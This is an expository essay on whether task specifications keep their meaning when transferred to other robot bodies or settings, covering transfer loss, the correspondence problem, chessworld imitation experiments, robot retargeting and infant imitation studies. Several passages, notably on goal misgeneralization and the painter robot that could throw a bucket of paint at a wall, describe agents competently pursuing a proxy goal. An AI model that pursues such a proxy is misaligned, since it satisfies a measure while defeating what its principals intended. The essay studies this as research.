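# Whether learned goals keep their meaning in another body or setting

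## What it means for a goal to carry over to another agent

Robots and software agents often get their goals from someone with a different body. For example, a person films a task that a robot must do with a gripper, or an engineer writes a reward for one machine and a later machine trains on it. The movements usually have to change, but whether the task stays the same is a separate question, which a few terms make fairly exact.

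*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), a study of how agents can learn from videos of other bodies, gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person will probably scoop them all up and drop them in together, while a gripper with two fingers may have to carry them one at a time. The researchers also filmed a longer version, in which the pens go into one cup and are then moved to another, 93 times with nine different hands and tools. A hand with all five fingers free took 10.8 seconds on average, tweezers 27.8 and a pair of clamps 38.1. All the videos show the same task, although they have little in common moment by moment.

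### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the pens, the cup and the gripper are. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as closing its fingers. The *transition dynamics* determine which state follows when a given agent takes a given action. A hand closing over the pile may pick up five pens, while the gripper picks up only one. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, for example one point for every pen that lands in the cup.

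Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define the *return* of a run as the sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is its average return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

An agent's *embodiment* is its body and its interface to the world, meaning its shape, its sensors, the actions it can take and the effects of those actions. Zakka and colleagues count the agent as part of the dynamics, so putting a new body in the same setting usually changes the dynamics. It can also change which actions are available. In the formal setup of *MOTIF* (2026), a method for transferring skills between robots, each robot has its own set of possible control signals, but all robots share the same instruction.

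This is why copying the policy tends to fail. A gripper that imitated the hand would close once over the pile and carry off whatever it caught. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained under, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to new ones. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is meant to exploit this by inferring a reward function from the behavior of an agent assumed to be pursuing it.

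A reward is only one kind of *task specification*, the general name for whatever tells an agent what to achieve.

| Form | For the pens | Where trouble can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | One point per pen in the cup | Anything the rule does not count, such as a broken pen |
| Goal image | A photograph of the full cup | Camera angle, or a human hand in the picture |
| Demonstrations | Videos of a hand filling the cup | Which parts of the movement belong to the task |
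| Instruction | "Put the five pens in the cup" | Physical details that the words leave out |
| Learned judge | A model that scores a video of the attempt | Bodies and scenes unlike those it learned from |

Current systems mix these forms. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that accepts video, images, language or any combination. The robot model in *π0.7* (2026) takes generated pictures of the near future along with its instructions, because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. However, visual goals can be sensitive to viewpoint and to differences in embodiment, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of learned judges. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot trials and found that even the leading ones had large and uneven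 gaps across robot bodies and scenes.

### A test and a measure

A specification keeps its meaning when transferred to a new agent if that agent's best behavior under it is also best, or nearly best, by the intended goal. The behavior doesn't have to resemble the original agent's, so a gripper that makes five trips can pass this test as easily as a hand that scoops once.

The shortfall, when there is one, is the *transfer loss*. Write $r$ for the intended reward, $\hat r$ for the transferred one and $P$ for the new dynamics. Then

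$$\text{transfer loss} = V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r).$$

The first term is the highest value, under the intended reward, that any policy can reach with the new body in the new surroundings. The second term is the value, also under the intended reward, of $\pi_P(\hat r)$, the policy the new agent would have if it optimized the transferred reward perfectly. Both terms use the new dynamics, so a gripper is compared with the best a gripper could do, even if a hand would be much faster.

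Suppose the intended reward is one point per pen in the cup. Someone who has watched only the hand writes a slightly different rule, which gives one point per pen but subtracts two points for every lift after the first. The hand does best under this rule by scooping up all five pens in one lift. That is also the best it can do by the intended reward, so the loss is zero. The gripper does best under the same rule by delivering one pen and stopping, because each further trip would add one point and subtract two. Since it could have delivered five pens, the loss is 5 − 1 = 4, leaving discounting aside.

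Villin and colleagues use this same difference and judge a reward by its largest loss over a set of dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize "nearly best" by calling a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most ε in every one of them. Both papers add a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, so that each reward has exactly one optimal policy. Without the bonus, a constant reward would make every policy optimal, and "the policy that is optimal for the transferred reward" could mean any policy.

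The size of the transfer loss depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying the intended reward by ten makes the loss ten times larger, although the agent behaves as before. A loss of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the 5 that was available. A loss of zero also does not prove that the two goals agree. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies are equally good there, so the loss is zero for any pair of rewards, including opposite ones. Transfer loss therefore describes a specification in a particular setting, and a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

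The formula also assumes that the transferred specification is a reward. An agent can optimize for an instruction or a goal image only through a model that interprets it, so that model has to carry over too.

### Failing at the task, and succeeding at another

Real agents do not optimize perfectly. If the new agent actually ends up with some policy $\pi$, its total shortfall by the intended reward splits in two:

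$$V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi}(r) = \underbrace{V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r)}_{\text{transfer loss}} + \underbrace{V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r) - V_P^{\pi}(r)}_{\text{effect of imperfect skill}}.$$

In a *capability failure*, the agent pursues the intended task but cannot carry it out. The first part is zero or close to it, and the second accounts for the failure. If the body makes the task impossible for any policy, both parts can be zero, because the best achievable value is itself low. In a *silent change of meaning*, the specification is unchanged and the agent acts competently, but it no longer pursues the intended task. The first part is then large. The second can even be negative, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal clumsily may do less damage than a skilled one.

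A likely case of capability failure comes from *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained robot models on recordings of people and robots and gave them goals as images. One goal was to put a glue stick in a pen holder. With no demonstrations of that task, four versions of the model succeeded in 0, 3, 1 and 4 of ten trials. These counts don't show why the other trials failed, but a separate comparison suggests that the problem was more likely physical control than the goal. When the researchers changed only the goal image, the robot took a bottle to a different place, either in front of a green block or on top of a purple one. It chose the right spot but was unsteady when letting go of the bottle on top of the block. After further training on robot demonstrations, the model also followed goal images that showed human hands in place of grippers. These are a few recorded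 runs, so they show that the goal can carry over but give little evidence of how often it does.

There are better numbers for the other failure. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take instructions in words. The policies succeeded in 98.2 to 100 percent of trials on a set of simulated tasks in which the robot fetches a named object. The researchers then kept each scene the same but asked for a different object, also visible and within reach. The robot went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. Two of the policies also ran on real robots, which went for the original object in 80.8 and 94.2 percent of trials.

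The link between scene and request had changed, but the robot's body had not. In many robot datasets, a given scene nearly always comes with the same task, so a policy can learn "fetch the usual object here" and appear to follow instructions. When the request changed, the robot still skillfully pursued the goal it had learned.

The high success rates before the swap could not show whether a policy followed the words or the scene, because both rules picked the same object. After the swap, the policies completed the requested task in 0 to 11.5 percent of simulated trials. That low rate alone doesn't show whether they pursued the wrong task or controlled the arm poorly. Poor control can be ruled out because they completed the *old* task in 69.5 to 95 percent of the same trials.

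The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues found that this check is ambiguous in the same two ways. The policy may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward is good, or it may happen to behave well in the setting where it is tested, even though the reward is bad. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a better policy does not by itself prove that its reward was faithful.

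Some researchers now record why a robot failed as well as whether it did. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) proposes four groups of causes. The first covers misread instructions and misidentified objects, which lead the system to choose the wrong goal. The other three cover commands that do not fit the new robot's interface, targets or motions beyond the new body's abilities, and problems during execution, such as unstable contact. Only the first group concerns the goal, and many tests cover only the others. For example, *FailBench* (2026), which measures how well vision-language models judge whether a robot succeeded, includes attempts that went wrong in execution but excludes those in which the intended action was already inappropriate.

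### What changes in a move

An agent's body can change while its goal stays the same. Domae and colleagues give the example of "lift the cup", which can require a different grasp when the hand has a different number of fingers. They add that the same command to move the end of an arm by a given distance may have different physical effects on another robot. A specification written in terms of results is more likely to carry over to a new body than one written in terms of movements, as the penalty on extra lifts showed.

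The *surroundings* can change while the body stays the same. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A, and nobody can tell that its preferences are wrong. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user, the transfer loss rises from 0 to 1, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

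The *level of skill* can also change while the body and the table stay the same. A weak agent may never find the behavior that a faulty specification rewards most, but a stronger agent may, so an improvement in skill can expose an error that was there from the start.

The question needs several kinds of evidence. Theorems can establish exactly when a reward must carry over, but only for agents and worlds that satisfy their assumptions. Small constructed worlds can show how badly a reward can do when it doesn't carry over. In one from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the exact opposite of the intended reward fits the expert's behavior almost perfectly under two sets of dynamics but does badly under a third. Experiments with infants and animals can show whether an observer reproduces a result or a movement, though the experimenter has to infer from behavior what the observer took the goal to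 be.

Simulations let experimenters change one thing at a time and compute the loss in intended reward, which they wrote themselves. Much of the work on goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations that differ from training, relies on this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, defines the dangerous shift as one from training levels where the proxy and the true goal rarely call for different behavior to later levels where they usually do.

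Real robots add friction, slipping and imperfect cameras. Experiments with them usually count successes instead of specifying a full intended reward, and the best achievable behavior is unknown, so the formula can rarely be calculated. With language models used as agents, the question extends to instructions and conversations, where even the intended goal may exist only in a person's mind.

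## The correspondence problem: what counts as doing the same thing with a different body

The formula for transfer loss can only be used when the intended reward is known. An agent that learns by watching often has only a record of what another body did, so it needs some other way to tell whether its own behavior counts as doing the same thing. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied imitation in animals and machines, called this the *correspondence problem*.

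Even between similar bodies, where the match can seem obvious, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that more than one answer is possible. Someone facing a person who raises their left arm can copy them by raising the left arm or, like a mirror image, the right. If a demonstrator gets at some chocolate by unwrapping the box without tearing the paper, the imitator may also have to keep the paper intact, or may only have to open the box. Dissimilar bodies leave even more undecided. A dolphin copying a person's wave, for example, has to use its fins.

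### The problem in words and in symbols

In the informal version, an observed agent (the *model*) starts in some state and passes through a sequence of subgoals. The imitator starts from a corresponding state and has to find actions its own body can perform that lead through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal can be a state, an action or an effect on the surroundings. Nobody needs to have intended a subgoal, because an observer may simply attribute it.

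The formal version describes each agent by its possible states and actions. A correspondence between two agents then has two parts:

- The *state relation* Φ lists pairs $(x, y)$ in which the imitator's state $x$ counts as matching the model's state $y$.
- The *action relation* Ψ lists pairs $(s, t)$ in which the imitator's action sequence $s$ counts as matching the model's sequence $t$. It pairs whole sequences because one movement by the model may take the imitator several.

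The two relations have to fit together:

$$\text{if } (x,y)\in\Phi \text{ and } (s,t)\in\Psi, \text{ then } (xs,\, yt)\in\Phi.$$

Here $xs$ is the state that the imitator reaches by performing $s$ from $x$, and $yt$ is the state that the model reaches by performing $t$ from $y$. Corresponding actions from corresponding states must therefore lead to corresponding states. The relations can be many-to-many, and they can leave some states or actions unmatched, so a robot without legs can still match a person's waving arms. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001), in *Like Me?*, call such mappings partial relational homomorphisms, meaning that they preserve how actions change states where they are defined.

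To pose the problem, an observer cuts the model's behavior into $k$ action sequences $t_1, \dots, t_k$, which take the model from $y_0$ through the states $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The imitator has to find Φ and Ψ, start from a corresponding state $x_0$ and perform $s_1, \dots, s_k$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_i d\big((y_i, t_i),\,(x_i, s_i)\big).$$

The *error measure* $d$ gives a number to each mismatch. The *granularity* $k$ is the number of points at which the comparison takes place.

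Without $d$ and $k$, the fitting condition excludes very little. If we match every state of a gripper to every state of a hand, the condition holds for any pairing of actions, even one that pairs sweeping the pens onto the floor with putting them in the cup. Nearly everything that makes a correspondence good therefore has to come from the measure.

### How the measure decides the kind of copying

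Animal behavior researchers have many names for copying, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn show that several of them describe the same problem with different choices of $d$ and $k$. The pens from the previous section illustrate the main kinds of copying.

| What $d$ scores | Granularity | Name | A gripper that has watched a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Any | Mimicry | Closes once over the pile and carries off whatever it caught |
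| Actions and states, with attributed subgoals | Fine | Imitation | Gathers, lifts, carries and releases in the same order, as nearly as two fingers allow |
| An attributed goal state only | Coarse, down to $k = 1$ | Goal emulation | Makes five trips, after which all five pens are in the cup |

The gripper that closes once may have no error when judged as a mimic but a large error when judged as a goal emulator. The reverse may be true if it makes five trips. $d$ can also define finer cases. If it is zero when the imitator reaches certain intermediate states and high otherwise, the imitator must pass through those states but can do anything between them.

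Similarity alone does not make one behavior a copy of another. According to *Nine billion correspondence problems* (Nehaniv, 2007), the copy must also depend on the imitator having registered the original, and something must have designed it to be similar. These conditions exclude coincidence but do not define "similar".

### Whether a match depends on the judge

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude that judging a match is largely subjective. The observer may be the demonstrator, the imitator or a third party, and different observers may attribute different goals to the same behavior. On this view, no correspondence is correct in itself, and no absolute threshold separates a successful match from a failed one.

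One of their illustrations doesn't support the claim well. They imagine a bird that learns to copy a dog whistle at a pitch too high for people to hear. A person can judge the copy only with equipment that lowers the pitch, so observers with and without it differ because one lacks information. A better example would have observers who disagree despite having all the information, perhaps because one cares about the pitch and another about the rhythm. The mirrored arm is such an example, since everybody can see which arm went up.

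Even so, the observer chooses only the measure. Once $d$ and $k$ are fixed, the error is a matter of fact, and so is whether a given body can reduce it to zero.

The intended goal can often settle the choice as well. If the demonstrator wants pens in the cup, a measure that penalizes extra lifts is wrong for that purpose, even though it measures something correctly. Transfer loss settles the choice in the same way. A correspondence can therefore be correct for a goal without being correct in itself. This helps an observer who knows the goal, but an imitator that has only watched has to infer the goal from the behavior it is trying to match, and that behavior usually fits several goals.

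### Chess pieces as bodies

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, built a small world to study these choices. In *chessworld*, each kind of chess piece is a kind of body, and its rules of movement determine what that body can do. A queen moves around the board, and another piece starts from the same square and tries to follow. The pieces don't play chess or capture each other.

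The testbed has three granularities. At the end-point level, only the final square of the queen's walk counts. The trajectory level adds the square where each of the queen's moves ended, and the path level adds the squares the queen slid across. The researchers measured error as the distance between squares, using the number of columns plus the number of rows, the straight-line distance, or the larger of the column and row counts, which is the number of moves a king would need.

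A simple default algorithm generates the imitation. It takes the next target square, makes whichever single move brings the piece closest, and repeats this until the piece arrives or no move brings it closer. It then moves to the next target, carrying over any error. It never plans ahead, so it can't make a detour that begins by moving away from the target.

ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments) adds a library of correspondences, which it builds in two steps. When the imitator first sees the queen make a move, it stores the default algorithm's output under that move. The imitator also searches its own history in runs of two to four moves and computes each run's total displacement. If a run would have had exactly the same effect as a queen's move already in the library, ALICE adds the run as an alternative for that move. The next time the queen makes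 that move, the imitator picks at random among the best entries so far.

In the experiments the queen made 3,000 random moves, which the imitators saw as 300 sequences of ten, scored at trajectory level. The results depended on the body:

- The king and the rook followed perfectly with the default algorithm alone, the king in single steps and the rook with two moves for each diagonal.
- The knight reached fewer than 20 percent of the target squares on average with the default algorithm and did not improve. With ALICE it eventually became almost perfect. The difference was highly significant after about 75 sequences.
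- The bishop gained nothing noticeable from ALICE, because it can visit only half the squares on the board.

The knight still made occasional errors near the edges, where a stored detour would have taken it off the board. When the researchers repeated the walk in the middle of a 100-by-100 board, the knight's score stayed at 100 percent once the library had enough entries. A stored correspondence that works in one place can therefore fail in another, even though neither body has changed.

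Both the knight's early errors and the bishop's permanent ones are capability failures. The knight lacked a skill it could learn, while the bishop's body can't reach half the targets. The knight's 100 percent score is at trajectory level, which ignores the squares the queen slid across, so it doesn't show that the knight's route resembled the queen's.

Alissandrakis and colleagues found that switching between the three distances hardly changed the scores, although it did change the character of the routes. A likely reason is that all three distances are zero only when the two squares coincide. A piece that can reach the target exactly is therefore perfect by any of them, and the choice of distance affects only which near miss counts as best. Changing the granularity, however, can change which imitations count as perfect.

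### One move, three bodies

A single move is enough to show this. Suppose the queen moves from d1 to d4, sliding across d2 and d3.

A knight can get from d1 to d4 in three hops, by way of e3 and c2, but only by leaving the d column. The second hop takes it farther from d4, so the default algorithm would never choose this route and would leave the knight on a square next to d4. ALICE could add the route if the knight had made those three hops earlier, in any order.

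A bishop on d1 stands on a light square and can only move to other light squares, so it can't reach d4, which is dark. One of its better attempts goes through e2 and d3 to e4, next to the target.

The path score is the sum of the distances between the three squares each piece visits and d2, d3 and d4, in that order. The knight's first two squares are each one diagonal step from the queen's, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2}$, and its third matches exactly. The bishop's first and third squares are each one square off, and its second matches exactly.

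| Piece | Squares visited | End-point error | Path error, straight line | Path error, king's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | d2, d3, d4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight | e3, c2, d4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Bishop | e2, d3, e4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The knight is the better imitator if we compare end points. If we compare paths, the bishop is better when distance is measured in a straight line, and the two are equal when it is measured in king's moves. Three judges who agree about every square could therefore reach three different verdicts by using different measures.

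The choice of distance measure can even determine whether the bishop moves at all. If distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows, d4 is three away from d1, and every possible first move leaves the bishop at least three away, so the default algorithm keeps it on d1. By straight-line distance, e2 is closer to d4 than d1 is, so the bishop moves.

A finer granularity doesn't guarantee a closer likeness, either. A knight can reach any neighboring square here in three hops, so it can land on d2, d3 and d4 in turn in nine hops, for example by going through e3 and c4 to reach d2. If the score counts only those three landings, its path error is zero. But its other six hops land outside the column, twice as many hops as the short version had in total.

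Which piece better imitates the queen depends on what the queen was doing. If she was delivering something to d4, the knight has done the task and the bishop has failed. If she was patrolling the d column, the knight's short route misses d2 and d3, while the bishop at least touches d3. Knowing the goal would determine which measure to use, but both goals would lead to the same queen move. Someone who has seen only that move can't choose between them without further evidence or an assumption.

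### Choosing which result to match

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues found in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* that matching results instead of movements still leaves much to decide about what counts as doing the same thing. Their system, JABBERWOCKY, recorded a person moving three colored blocks around a surface 50 cm square and turned the recording into commands for other bodies. It compared only what happened to the blocks and ignored the person's arms and posture.

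Even for position, there were several *effect metrics*. Suppose a person slides a cup from the 10 cm mark to the 20 cm mark, leaving it 5 cm short of a plate. On the robot's table, the cup starts at 15 cm and the plate is at 40 cm.

| What the robot matches | Where the cup ends |
|---|---|
| The same displacement, 10 cm to the right | 25 cm |
| The same final position | 20 cm |
| The same position relative to the plate | 35 cm |

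The same question arises with rotation, since the robot can turn an object by the same angle as the person did or turn it to face the same way as the person's object. If both tables start the same and the moves come in the same order, all of these metrics agree, so the robot can't tell from the demonstration which one the person had in mind. When the starting positions differ, the robot generally can't satisfy all of them.

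In the reported runs, the blocks started from a different arrangement than in the demonstration. The system matched the red block's final position, the green block's displacement and the blue block's position relative to the other two, so one demonstration produced three kinds of "same result". Two simulated bodies carried out the plan: a set of three wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks, and an arm that could pick blocks up. The wheeled robots couldn't reproduce the blocks' orientation as they moved, so the system left orientation out of the comparison for them.

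The runs show that each metric is workable, but not which one a person would have wanted, because the researchers chose the metrics in advance. They had planned a module that would work out what to imitate from the demonstration, but warned that there might not always be a single correct choice. Obstacles make the choice harder. If the person moved a block 10 cm and the robot's block is only 6 cm from the edge, the robot should push it as far as it will go in one setting and leave it alone in another.

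The ALICE paper gives a more worrying example of matching results. A robot painter on a building site watches a person paint a wall. It could copy each brush stroke, or it could aim only for a wall evenly covered with paint, for example by throwing a bucket of paint at it. A throw that happened to cover the wall evenly would fully meet that measure. Alissandrakis and colleagues suggest that the evaluation should also require keeping paint off the windows and the carpet.

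That addition rules out the bucket, but it comes from general knowledge of what people want from painters. The person kept the carpet clean during the demonstration, but also stood on a particular ladder and perhaps whistled, and nothing in Φ, Ψ or the recording marks the carpet as important and the whistling as incidental. "Match the result" has no single meaning until someone says which parts of the world belong to the result. Throwing the bucket changes the meaning of the goal unnoticed, and the choice of measure allows that change.

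### What current robot systems choose to match

Robotics now has more data and much better controllers, but designers still choose what has to match between bodies. The many methods of *retargeting*, which converts one body's recorded behavior into behavior for another, differ mainly in this choice. *TopoRetarget* (2026) preserves the spatial relations between a hand and the object it holds. *CEI* (2026) represents each gripper by a set of points and directions and treats two grippers as functionally similar when those sets nearly coincide. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026) retargets the motion of the object and uses the human hand only as evidence of when and where contact happened.

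Domae and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing what the robot should match. Matching the meaning of a task puts few limits on how the new body moves, but the robot must then work out safe motion, contact and recovery for itself. Matching how an object should move gives more guidance without requiring the robot to copy human joint movements.

Matching the object doesn't ensure that a robot can complete the task. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* reports 157 simulated pairings of a robot with a demonstration, drawn from 42 recordings and eight robots. Of these, 31.2 percent passed, 52.2 percent failed, and the system refused another 14 percent. A description of the robot predicted these outcomes barely better than guessing.

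The measure also affects which body looks like the best imitator. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained 11 simulated humanoids to reproduce 13 recordings of human movement. Ranking them by the positions of points on the body gave almost the same order as ranking them by joint positions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. For two measures based on velocity, the correlation was only about 0.6. As in chessworld, measures of different things agree much less than related measures do.

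*The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robot imitation, defines what counts as success at each of four levels. The robot must reproduce a motion at the first level, the final state of the objects at the second, the task with different objects at the third, and the task by other suitable means at the fourth. A similar trajectory earns no credit at the second level. This is a sound way to run a test because the robot's designers know which level applies, but a robot in a kitchen isn't told which level each demonstration calls for.

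### Whether the newest methods choose the measure

Two works from 2026 restate the correspondence problem in terms of what matters to the task. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, a position paper, propose *task-preserving retargeting*. Let $u$ be the physical action inferred from a human demonstration, $a$ the robot's action and $s$ the state of the objects. The robot should choose $a$ so that

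$$\Delta_g(s, a) \approx \Delta_g(s, u),$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the effect that matters under the goal $g$. For opening a drawer this is how far the drawer moves, and for packing it is whether the object ends up inside the container.

The subscript improves on an unexplained error measure because it makes the measure's dependence on the goal explicit. Karcini and colleagues insist on this dependence. A cup resting on a table is a success for "put the cup down" and a failure for "pick up the cup", so a state counts as a success only relative to a goal.

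However, the formula doesn't supply $g$ or a way to get from $g$ to the right $\Delta_g$. For $g$, the paper proposes a "data engine" that would infer goals, contacts and rewards from video, sensors and language, but it calls learning to make that inference a central open question. Finding the right $\Delta_g$ is just as hard. If opening a drawer means only moving it a certain distance, then yanking it so hard that the contents fly out preserves the effect. The paper's strongest form of retargeting also preserves the constraints of the task, which would rule this out, but a person or a system still has to identify those constraints.

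*Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set of causal variables for person and robot. Its general template has four: the starting conditions, the attempted manipulation, the resulting change in the object and the final effect. The variables have the same meaning for both bodies, but the mechanisms that connect them may differ.

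Zhang and colleagues give the example of moving a bowl into a drawer. The bowl travels with the arm if the arm makes the transport motion and the grip holds, and it arrives if it travels and the drawer is open. In a successful run, all three conditions are needed to explain the outcome. If the arm moves but the grip fails, the failed grip alone explains why the bowl stayed behind. Their method uses this kind of reasoning, which they take from Judea Pearl's theory of *causal beams*, to select which conditions to pass to the robot's controller at each moment. They stress that reaching the same end point doesn't show that the same dependencies produced it.

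Adding the method to existing robot models brought small gains in simulation. On one set of 50 tasks, success rose from 92.93 to 94 percent, and without the human videos it was 92.8 percent. On a real robot with two arms, the model succeeded in 137 of 200 trials without the method and 153 with it. That gap is encouraging, though chance could account for part of it. A real-robot trial counted as a success if the object was in the right place and stayed there after release. The trials therefore measured only the end point, which Zhang and colleagues say is insufficient, and can't show whether the robot preserved anything more.

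The human videos didn't determine the shared variables either. They trained part of the system to recognize 174 categories of human action. The labels for the variables came from robot demonstrations, and the possible dependencies came from task specifications and templates that the researchers had written beforehand. The causal method chooses among the variables in a template, so it can't identify one that is missing. For example, a painting template with variables for the paint, the wall and the final coat but none for the carpet wouldn't distinguish painting the wall carefully from throwing a bucket of paint at it and getting paint on the carpet.

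## Experiments on whether infants and animals copy the goal or the movement

Young children learn a great deal by watching people with larger and more skillful bodies, without being given a list of the variables that matter. To find out what children take from a demonstration, psychologists have staged ones in which the movement is a poor guide to the goal, either because the attempt fails or because something forces the demonstrator to act oddly.

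### Finishing an act that failed

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with each of five unfamiliar toys. For example, the adult pulled at the ends of a small dumbbell but one hand slipped off, or he dropped a string of beads just outside a cylinder. He tried three times with each toy and failed in a different way each time. He didn't mention the failure or show it in his face. The child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

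Forty children took part, ten in each of four groups.

| What the children saw | Intended acts they performed, out of five |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts only | 4.0 |
| The completed acts | 3.8 |
| The adult handling the toys in other ways | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who had seen an adult only pretend to try and fail did as well as those who had seen the completed acts, and they weren't significantly slower. They worked out what the adult was trying to do from the failed attempts.

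Children of this age can copy movements as well as goals. In the third group, the adult did arbitrary things such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward, and nine of the ten children reproduced at least one of these acts. What children copy therefore depends on what they have seen.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult's hands with mechanical pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off in much the same way. Eighteen of the 30 children who watched a person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with three of the 30 who watched the machine, even though both groups watched closely. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds attribute goals to people but not to things.

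The path of the movement evidently wasn't enough to convey the goal. One weakness of the comparison is that watching the machine may have discouraged children from pulling the dumbbell apart. In the first experiment, six of the 20 children in the two control groups pulled it apart without having seen anyone try. That is a higher rate than after the machine, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the machine had this effect. Meltzoff left open whether the children thought about an intention in the adult's mind or only about the goal of the act. Either would be enough for them to carry the task over to their own hands.

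### The lamp and the blanket

In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, an adult switched on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with his forehead. A week later, eight of twelve 14-month-olds also touched the lamp with their heads, although using a hand would have been easier.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated this experiment in 2002 with one change. For some infants, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. For the others, her hands were free. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied the head touch (69 percent), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21 percent).

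The researchers called this *rational imitation*. Király, Csibra and Gergely explain in *Beyond rational imitation* that the theory behind it relates an agent's goal, its action and the constraints of its situation. If we assume that people choose the most efficient action available, we can work out any one of these from the other two. An infant who sees a woman clutching a blanket can infer that she used her head because she had no free hand. The infant's own hands are free, so it can pursue the same goal without using its head. If the woman's hands were free, the blanket wouldn't explain the head touch, and the infant may suppose that using the head has some advantage.

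On this reading, 14-month-olds interpret behavior in light of what the demonstrator could have done, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. They then leave out the parts that were due to the demonstrator's limits, as they must to transfer the goal to another body.

But the infants in both groups also used their hands on the lamp. They all seem to have understood that it could be lit by hand, so the blanket affected only whether they added the head touch. The theory also counts copying the head touch as rational when the adult's hands were free, and counts not copying it as rational when they were occupied. Király and Gergely, who helped propose the theory, later accepted that this made the appeal to rationality essentially unfalsifiable.

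### Posture and distraction

Bekkering also came to doubt the first explanation. With Markus Paulus and others, he proposed that infants copy a movement more readily when it resembles one they can make, because seeing it activates their own motor program. This is called *motor resonance*. Infants usually put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean toward the lamp, which matches what an adult with free hands does but not what an adult wrapped in a blanket does.

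*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which Paulus and colleagues tried to separate posture from constraint. In one condition, the adult's hands were on the table but occupied, each holding a ball, yet infants often copied the head touch. In another, her hands were free but hidden under a blanket fastened with a large button, and infants copied the head touch less often. Both results fit motor resonance better than rational imitation.

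Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may not know what a button does and may have thought the hidden hands were holding the blanket. This is a reasonable objection to the button condition, but it doesn't explain the result with the balls, which were in plain view. A defender of rational imitation would need another explanation for that result, perhaps that the adult could have put the balls down.

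Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed an even simpler explanation in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*: a woman wrapped in a blanket is a strange sight and draws infants' attention away from her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, playing ball with her feet, so the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but she put two red smiley faces on the table.

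| Condition | Rational imitation predicts | Distraction predicts | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | More copying | More copying | 10 of 14 |
| Hands occupied | Less copying | Less copying | 4 of 14 |
| Hands occupied, blanket familiar | Less copying | More copying | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces | More copying | Less copying | 8 of 15 |

The third row matters most because the infants had even longer to notice that the adult couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as if her hands had been free. The fourth row is much weaker evidence because its result did not differ significantly from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues say that their findings rule out rational imitation. That claim seems too strong for a comparison between groups of 14 and 15, but the result with the familiar blanket is a serious problem for the original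 account.

### Whether the adult is teaching

Király and colleagues kept part of the original idea but gave communication a larger role. In their revised account, an infant expects something worth learning when an adult looks at it and calls its name. If the adult then uses her head for no apparent reason, the infant treats using the head as a subgoal of lighting the lamp. If a blanket explains the head touch, the infant learns only that touching the lamp lights it. In terms of the correspondence problem, the infant uses the adult's manner and situation to judge how finely to divide the task.

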